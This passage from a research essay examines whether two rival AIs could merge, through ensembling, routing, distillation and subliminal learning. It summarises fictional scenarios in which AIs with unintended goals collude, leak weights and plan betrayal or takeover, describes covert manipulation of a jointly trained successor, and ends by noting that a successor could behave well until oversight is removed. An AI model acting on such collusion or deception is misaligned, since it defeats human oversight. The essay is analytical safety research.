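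Differing tokenisers are a more practical obstacle here too. *Cool-Fusion* (2024) reports that LLaMA-3 and Phi-3 share only 6.4% of their tokens, so it compares short stretches of text that both vocabularies can represent. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) instead requires the models to produce the same string of characters, and any model whose output is shorter generates more tokens until it catches up. Combining the outputs of models from different lineages is therefore much easier than combining their weights, which requires aligning their neurons even if they share a tokeniser.

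### How well does it work?

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the geometric mean on copies of LLaMA2-7B, each fine-tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. The geometric mean gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups for every pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three had equal shares. Joint training was still better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

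They also combined three models from the Tülu family, one with 7 billion weights and two with 13 billion. Models of different sizes can't descend from one base model, so the experiment also tests what happens without a shared reference. The table lists the models' shares in that order.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
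| Safety specialist, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| General assistant, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Equal shares | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| Shares of 57–10–33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| Shares of 75–10–15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

All three combinations beat every parent at reasoning. But when each parent had an equal share, a third of the influence, coding fell below the level of the worst parent. The combination matched the coding specialist only when the specialist's share reached 75%. An equal split would therefore have served the specialist's owner badly, even though the system ran the specialist's whole network at every step.

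In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested whether the combination behaves as a jointly trained agent would, which none of the evidence above shows. They fine-tuned small language models on separate rewards, combined their outputs, and compared the combination with a network trained on the weighted sum of those rewards. In one test, the two rewards were for correct answers to mathematics problems and for the length of the answer. The combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained network's accuracy and within 15 word-pieces of its average answer length. The best single specialist could differ from it by as much as 10 points or 88 word-pieces. This is some of the best evidence that two trained networks can produce a chosen compromise, and not just keep two skills.

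The match was weaker in other tests. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how far the combination's word choices diverged from those of the jointly trained network, as a fraction of the reference model's divergence. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and a score of 1 means the combination is no closer than the reference model. For mixtures of 20 simple rewards, such as formality and vocabulary, the median was 0.24. For helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict more, it was 0.58, though from only three mixtures.

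When the researchers instead trained the specialists on fixed pairs of answers, the median was 1.05. Those combinations earned roughly the right reward, but more than half of them were further from the jointly trained network than the untouched reference was. Measuring reward alone would not have revealed this. Most of the models had 0.6 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test whether the method predicts rare failures.

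Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used the same formula to blend a fine-tuned model with its own reference model. They found that the blend behaved very much like a model retrained with a different penalty, but running both models doubled the time and memory needed to generate text. When they pushed the blend to ten times the original strength, its warnings about making a fake credit card started to lose coherence.

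### Routing between experts

A router is a small network that sets how much each of several larger networks contributes at each step. The parties could use one to implement an agreement that averaging weights can't, such as having A handle medical questions and B handle legal ones. But they would still need a rule for questions that are both medical and legal.

Most routers work inside the network, mixing the results of individual layers. In *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code, changing only the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer. They mixed the outputs of the matching blocks and tested the result on problems that needed both skills. As fine-tuning went on, the mixture improved at first and then got steadily worse, although both specialists kept improving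 at their own subjects. The copies' internal features had grown less alike, so each became less able to use what the other computed.

Routers did better than fixed mixtures, and better still when they could also draw on the next layer up, but the gains soon levelled off. On all three tests, the best router had a higher loss than a base model fine-tuned directly on the task, for example 1.17 against 1.04 on the problems that combined mathematics and code. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, which could adjust far more weights than the router had. The rise in the mixture's loss is a greater concern for two rivals, because the more thoroughly each trains its own agent, the less useful the agents may be to each other.

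### Joining layers from different networks

Features that two networks can't share directly may still be translatable. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built language models that run the first layers of one network, convert the result with a trained adapter, and run the remaining layers of another. The two networks, whose weights were left unchanged, were Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, which, unlike a transformer, processes text without storing a growing record of everything before it.

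The joined models could answer multiple-choice questions, and those whose writing the researchers checked produced grammatical text. A model with 5 layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV was about as accurate as RWKV alone. However, no joined model matched Pythia, the stronger parent. The conditions were also favourable, because the parents had the same tokeniser, depth and width, and their base models had learned from the same text collection. On Wikipedia articles, which the adapter hadn't trained on, the joined models predicted text much worse.

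Pari and colleagues had doubted that adapters would scale, because a large collection of models would need one for every combination. That matters less for two parties, who have only one pair of networks to connect. A bigger problem is that joining layers this way discards most of one network or part of both. If A's goal depends on its later layers, a model that uses only A's first five layers won't keep that goal, however good the adapter is.

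Other designs keep more of both networks. Kotama and colleagues describe the Bicameral Model, in which two language models each run all their own layers in parallel and exchange information through converters. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) presents a method for transferring what models from other families have learned into a chosen target model, while protecting what the target already does. This suits a developer who wants to improve one model, but rivals would first have to agree whose network is the target.

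Pari and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by having specialised models exchange language instead of internal features. Two AIs could do this without any new method for combining networks, but it is less clear that the result would be one agent.

### One agent or two under a contract?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a fictional scenario about an AI race, includes a merger of this kind. Agent-4, an American AI with goals of its own, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. China's leading AI, Deep-1, also has goals its developers didn't intend. Deep-1 starts some copies of Agent-4, talks to them and decides to cooperate. The two then form something like a "corporate merger", without anyone averaging their weights or writing a joint utility function. The merged organisation consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs, spread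 throughout the Chinese company's research.

The scenario's own commentary treats them as two parties, so on this account a corporate merger is an alliance that lasts while both sides need it. Each would do best to cooperate while that helped, then betray the other once it could seize power alone. Neither does so because neither is ever strong enough to do without the other. The arrangement is also easy to end. Within weeks the company freezes its copies of Agent-4, and Deep-1's successor carries on without them. When the two later negotiate over outer space, they claim separate shares, 50% for Deep-1's successor and 25% for Agent-4, because the successor has more computing power and a stronger government behind it.

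One can also argue that the two networks are one agent. For any strategy that two communicating AIs would choose together, one can describe a single AI that would choose the same strategy, so an outsider watching their behaviour couldn't tell whether there was one AI or two. If the two AIs bargain well and can choose lotteries between outcomes, their deal will also maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, two AIs that communicate well enough have already merged, regardless of how many networks they run on.

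That argument works for a single deal, but the weights in the sum may change with the next one. Suppose A and B are equally strong, have logarithmic utilities and split some matter evenly. If B later becomes twice as strong as A, the two might renegotiate and give B two thirds. An agent with a fixed joint utility function would keep dividing matter evenly, even if one of its parents would have become stronger. So two AIs act as one lasting agent only if something holds their shares constant when the balance of power shifts, and Agent-4 and Deep-1 have nothing that does this.

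A system that combines the networks' outputs could hold their shares constant, because the shares are numbers in its formula. But whoever controls the computer can change them, even to negative values. Shi and colleagues tried negative shares with a helpful model and a harmless one. When the helpful model's share was 2 and the harmless model's was −1, the system's harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, and larger negative shares lowered it further. A party that contributes its network therefore gives the operator a way to pursue the opposite of its goal. To prevent this, the parties would need hardware that neither could tamper with.

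The two networks would still have separate interests. If A's network kept learning inside the combined system, it could learn to exaggerate its probabilities, since extreme values have more influence on a geometric mean. Freezing its weights would help, but a capable network might still infer from the text so far that another network was overruling it, and adjust its probabilities in response. Each party would have to keep checking that the other's network wasn't distorting its probabilities, which would bring back the perpetual agency costs that Dai's merger was supposed to end.

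## Can a new network be trained to pursue both parties' goals?

Two parties could leave their own networks unchanged and train a third to pursue both parties' goals. In principle, the third network can have any design and start from any weights, and nobody has to find a goal inside either original network.

Dai's 2008 proposal had this form. A later question on the forum LessWrong, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, again raised the doubt that AIs will have explicit utility functions to combine. The questioner thought that if they don't, saying AIs could merge their utility functions would be little better than saying humans could, and compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans looking at each other's MRI scans.

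Dai answered that AIs that keep improving themselves will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable record of their values, because this makes them harder to manipulate and helps them coordinate. He added that AIs can merge without utility functions, by negotiating and then jointly building successors with compromise values. He thought this would be much easier and more effective for AIs than the closest human equivalent, which might be having and raising children together.

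Parents, however, usually keep their property for decades while they see how a child turns out. Merging AIs would hand over everything once the successor was ready, so they would have to trust its training much more than parents have to trust an upbringing. Dai also expected AIs with simple values, such as maximising paperclips, to have an advantage here, and considered that bad news. A simple goal is presumably easier to teach to a successor and to check afterwards.

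### Consensus-1

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), America and China each depend on a very capable AI with goals its developers didn't intend. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed, and the AIs propose a peace deal in which a successor they design together, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs and "inherits the distorted values of both parents, and has no rival", though officially it is "programmed to desire the success and flourishing of both America and China". International monitors watch the old models being replaced, but knowing which model runs on a chip isn't enough to predict what that model will pursue.

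In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs to build a shared successor implausible. The American AI is much more capable, so the Chinese one couldn't tell whether its partner was rigging the successor. Gatlen also argues that a model's values are fused with the rest of its architecture. He gives a 90.1% chance that the American AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy, though he describes his probabilities as intuition.

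The worry about rigging matters less if war is bad enough. In Gatlen's example, fighting has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of an American win and a 10% chance of a Chinese one. Suppose the two agree on a successor that gives the Chinese AI a 20% share. If the Chinese AI believes there is a probability c that it has been cheated out of everything, its expected share is

0.2 × (1 − c),

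which is better than fighting as long as c is below one half. It could accept the deal while being fairly suspicious. Gatlen suggests that the AIs might instead hold a lottery over which of them to delete, but then something has to guarantee that the loser really is deleted.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario about competing AIs proposes that Consensus-1 instead enforce a treaty limiting each AI's share of the resources in space. It could do this without sharing either party's goal, because it would only need a rule about who may use what. Such a rule is much easier to state and check than a blend of two goals. But the parties would remain separate agents and would have to trade to put each resource to its best use.

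Gatlen also objects that values are hard to extract, but this is a weaker objection to a method that copies a network's behavior without identifying its values.

### Learning from two teachers

One method, distillation, trains a student network to imitate the outputs of one or more teachers. With two language models as teachers, a round of training might start with the student writing a response to a prompt. At each position in the response, both teachers assign a probability to every possible next word-piece, given the text so far. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teachers'. After enough rounds, the parties can delete the teachers and run only the student.

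This is on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text it wrote itself. In the older off-policy form, the student imitates text written by the teachers. On-policy distillation lets the teachers correct the student in the situations its own choices lead to, including ones a competent teacher would never get into.

The usual measure of how far one set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

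KL(P‖Q) = sum over options of P × log(P ÷ Q).

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, but it isn't symmetric. If P gives two options 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. Developers can minimise either KL(teacher‖student) or KL(student‖teacher). A perfect copy of a single teacher minimises both, but the two measures lead to different compromises when there are two teachers whose outputs differ.

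### The training objective sets the compromise

Let p_A and p_B be the teachers' probabilities, p the student's, and s A's share. If the parties minimise KL(teacher‖student), the objective is

s × KL(p_A‖p) + (1 − s) × KL(p_B‖p).

Expanding the logarithms leaves only one term that depends on the student:

−sum of [s × p_A + (1 − s) × p_B] × log p.

A term like this is smallest when p equals the expression in brackets, so the best student gives each option the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities.

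If the parties minimise KL(student‖teacher), the objective becomes

s × KL(p‖p_A) + (1 − s) × KL(p‖p_B) = sum of p × log[p ÷ (p_A^s × p_B^(1 − s))].

This is smallest when p is proportional to p_A^s × p_B^(1 − s), the weighted geometric mean. In the earlier example with three actions and equal shares, the action acceptable to both parties gets a probability of 35% under KL(teacher‖student) and 50% under KL(student‖teacher). If both teachers come from one reference model, training on the joint reward would ideally produce the geometric mean too, so KL(student‖teacher) is the natural choice for merging values. Both results assume that the student can match any set of probabilities, which a small network can't do.

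The geometric mean is easier to manipulate, though. Suppose A chooses paperclips over thumbtacks 80% of the time and B does the opposite. Under either objective, a student that weights them equally chooses each item half the time. If A's owner secretly alters its network to choose paperclips 99.9% of the time, a student that learns the average chooses paperclips 60% of the time, and one that learns the geometric mean chooses them 94% of the time. The average limits the damage because B's 80% for thumbtacks keeps the student's rate of choosing thumbtacks at 40% or higher, whatever A does. Parties that don't trust each other might reasonably prefer the average, even though it is a cruder compromise.

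It also matters who writes the training text. In the earlier example, teacher A passes an obstacle on the left and teacher B passes it on the right. If each teacher drives half of the training examples, the student can learn to pick a side at random and stay on it, because every example that starts on the left also ends there. If both teachers instead grade the student's own driving, B may keep pushing the student to the right after it has started left.

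Training can also avoid the problem of the two roads, where combining the networks' probabilities one step at a time fails to account for a later dispute. If the student minimises the total divergence over whole routes, the disagreement at the fork counts against the turn that led to it. However, developers often use a simpler version. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds each response fixed while updating the student, so the student learns to match its teacher at each position but not to steer away from later disputes.

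### How developers combine specialists

Distilling several specialists into one model has quickly become common. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed on-policy distillation instead of merging the specialists' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then distilling them into a single model by minimizing KL(student‖teacher). *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses KL(teacher‖student) with four teachers.

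Some of these specialists differ in what they are willing to do as well as what they know. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, including ones for safety, human preference and abstention. Beam had only two teachers, one for reasoning and carrying out tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation, which sounds close to merging two agents with different priorities.

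But the two teachers never supervised the same response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that each response gets one teacher, chosen by the type of task. Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash also used one teacher at a time, as did *Motif 3* (2026), which had seven specialists. The student therefore never has to compromise between two teachers, and the results above about averages and geometric means don't apply.

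This kind of training divides the work between teachers instead of blending their goals. Two rivals could agree to have A's network teach the student how to behave in factories and B's how to behave in offices, but they would have to negotiate which situations belong to each. And if the student later had to choose between building a factory and an office on the same site, its training wouldn't have covered that choice, which is the kind of conflict a value merger has to settle.

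### Distillation compared with weight merging

Distillation can keep much more of what specialists learned than weight merging does, but only if it is done carefully. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with extensive fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They then tried to combine all six into one model. The table shows each method's average score across the six fields and the share of the specialists' improvement it recovered.

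| Method | Average score | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain average of weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES-Merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| The six specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

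Basic distillation recovered less of the improvement than TIES-Merging, and it left the model worse than it started at business tasks that required tools. The full method came very close to the specialists. However, there were only 3.6 points of improvement to recover, and outsiders can't check many of the tests because they are internal to the company.

Rivals would disagree over some of the changes that made the difference. Responses averaged 5,400 word-pieces on tool-using tasks and 1,100 on perception tasks. The basic version of the training averaged the loss over all word-pieces, so each tool-using question had about five times the influence of a perception question. A rival that noticed this first could gain influence just by supplying prompts that need long answers. Liang and colleagues corrected the imbalance by giving every teacher an equal share.

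They also added a frozen copy of the student's starting point as an extra teacher, to keep the student from drifting, and gave it the same share as each specialist. That share is a seventh with six specialists, but it would be a third with two parties, and neither party would have chosen the behaviour it teaches.

Weight merging did much better when Chang and colleagues combined five specialist models that work with images and text. The shared base model averaged 58.1, an equally weighted merge averaged 67.6, and the best specialist in each field averaged 70.9. A short round of distillation raised the merged model to 69.8. The same distillation starting from the base model reached only 66.5, which was lower than the merged model's score before any training.

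Liang and colleagues think that merging works less well when specialists have moved far from their common starting point, as theirs had. That may explain the difference, but the percentages aren't really comparable, because the base model in Chang and colleagues' study was weak at finding things on a computer screen, and over half of the merge's total gain came from that field.

### Teachers from other lineages

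Both studies got their best results by first averaging the specialists' weights and then distilling. Averaging requires a shared base model, so these methods lose the main advantage of training a successor, which is that the parents can be unrelated. Liang and colleagues found that averaging helps because it makes the student's likely next word-pieces overlap more with the teachers'. When the overlap is low, the student has more trouble learning from the teachers' corrections.

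Even a teacher trained from the same base model can differ too much from the student for the student to learn from it well. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-4B in which a student that started from the shared base model learned from a finance specialist trained with reinforcement learning, but struggled to learn from medicine and tool-use specialists trained on written examples.

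*MOPD* (2026) reports a more direct test with an outside teacher. The researchers trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B student with several teachers that shared its origin, and it scored 51.46 on a mathematics competition. When they replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has a different origin, the score fell to 45.63, even though the new teacher was stronger. With another version of the loss, which had worked about as well as the standard one when the teachers shared an origin, training collapsed and the student scored 0.94. This suggests that the method would work poorly for two rivals whose networks have nothing in common. However, the researchers may not have tuned it for outside teachers, and rivals with a lot at stake could spend far more effort on it.

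Differing tokenisers are a problem here too, because a divergence compares probabilities for the same options. If A treats "thumbtack" as one word-piece and the student splits it into "thumb" and "tack", the student's probability for "thumb" should match the total that A gives to every continuation starting with those letters. If A splits the word and the student doesn't, and A gives "thumb" 20% and then "tack" 90%, the student should give the whole word 18%. This quickly gets complicated over a full vocabulary, so a common shortcut is to compare only the word-pieces that both vocabularies contain.

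The parties can avoid the tokeniser problem by having the teachers write text and training the student on it. This works between any two networks, but the text doesn't show how the teachers rated the options they didn't choose. If a good compromise is each party's second choice, and the teachers always write their first choice, the compromise will never appear in the student's training data. Another option is to train the student on ranked answers. Zheng and colleagues mention InfiFPO, a 2025 method that does this to transfer abilities from different kinds of models into one. They note that it takes a lot of computation and that its published version uses an outside reward model to rank the answers. Rivals would have to agree on that reward model, and it would influence the result.

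### Subliminal learning

All of these tests measure skills. It is harder to establish whether a student also picks up its teacher's goals, but a 2025 discovery suggests that more can pass between networks than the training text seems to contain. Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained another copy of the same model on those lists. Although the lists didn't mention cats, the second copy sometimes developed a preference for them too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

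Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and explained it by the copies' shared starting point. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a network with a single output. Let v be the teacher's task vector, and let g list how strongly the output for some input responds to each weight. If v is small, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about g · v, the sum of the products of matching entries. A student that starts at the base model and takes one training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by

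η × (g · v) × g,

where η is the learning rate. How far this moves the student in the direction of v depends on

η × (g · v)²,

which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. A student from a different lineage has no such guarantee at all, because its weights don't play the same roles as the teacher's.

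This would make the choice of the student's starting weights important to both parties. If A and B were built from different base models and the student starts from A's, it could pick up A's tendencies even where the training text doesn't show them, but B's only where the text does. Starting from random weights would be fairer but would require training a new base model.

One party could also use the effect to cheat. Both parties might inspect every line of the training text and find only numbers and harmless conversation, yet the successor could still inherit one party's preferences.

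### Does subliminal learning need a shared base model?

Several experiments in 2026 supported Cloud and colleagues' finding that this kind of transmission depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions. With OLMo as the teacher, the Qwen student named all three animals less often than it normally did. With Qwen as the teacher, the OLMo student named dogs 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% normally, and tigers less often than before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. The researchers trained a model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A copy of the same model got better at counting letters but stayed far below the teacher. A model from a different family scored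 9.5%, while a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 9.3%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and reached a different conclusion. They trained small student models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more than any control student did. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% passed, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. This is more than chance would produce, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is usually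 weak without one.

Transfer was much more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, as it does in on-policy distillation. The researchers removed any text that mentioned the animal, yet a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher still assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

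They also found that transfer can be very lopsided. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. Nor did the strength of a teacher's preference determine how much of it the student acquired. When the researchers put statements about the animal at the start of each training document instead of at the end, the teacher became about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias. In a merger, two teachers could therefore hold their goals equally strongly and have equal shares in the training, yet influence the successor very unequally.

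The traits a student acquires may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A small difference hardly matters for a favourite animal, but a small change in a goal could matter a great deal to an agent that pursues it on a large scale.

It's unclear how much we can learn about goals from these experiments. Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models with 160 million weights, and measured how likely a model was to produce a certain word. A network that often produces the word "bear" may not act to help bears. The experiments are decent evidence that distillation passes on more than the parties can find by reading the training text, but not that it passes on whatever makes an agent's choices consistent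 in new situations.

### Situations the teachers never showed

A student can match both teachers throughout training and still have learned something else, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. If the parties test the student in n randomly chosen situations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3 ÷ n of situations like those. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures in a million decisions. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of situations they didn't test.

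In some ways, though, the parties are better placed than the developers who trained the CoinRun agent. Teachers that are still running can respond to any situation the parties invent, including levels with the coin in the middle, until the student stops making mistakes. Each party also has a strong reason to look for cases in which the student neglects that party's goal, so the two might well find more faults than one developer testing its own product.

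The parties could also train the successor on the two networks' combined scores, as Dai's proposal about scoring parts suggested, in addition to having it imitate them. The successor could then find compromises that neither teacher would have proposed, but it could also find plans that exploit errors in the scores. The parties would probably want to use both methods and look closely wherever the two gave different results.

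The teachers' cooperation also has limits. Each would be training an agent that will control all of that teacher's resources, which gives the teacher a reason to act more stubbornly during training than it otherwise would. If one party is much more capable, the weaker one may be unable to think of tests that the stronger one hasn't prepared for. Neither teacher can demonstrate how to behave after the merger, because neither has ever controlled both parties' resources with no rival left. They could describe that situation in a prompt and record each network's answer about what it would do, but the answer may be a poor guide to how the network would actually use that much power.

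A gradual handover would give the parties some evidence of whether the successor pursues both goals. They could let it manage 1% of their assets, then 5%, and take the assets back if it neglected either goal. This would temporarily bring back the monitoring that a merger was meant to remove. But a successor with goals of its own, if it understood the arrangement, would have a strong reason to behave well until the handover was complete.
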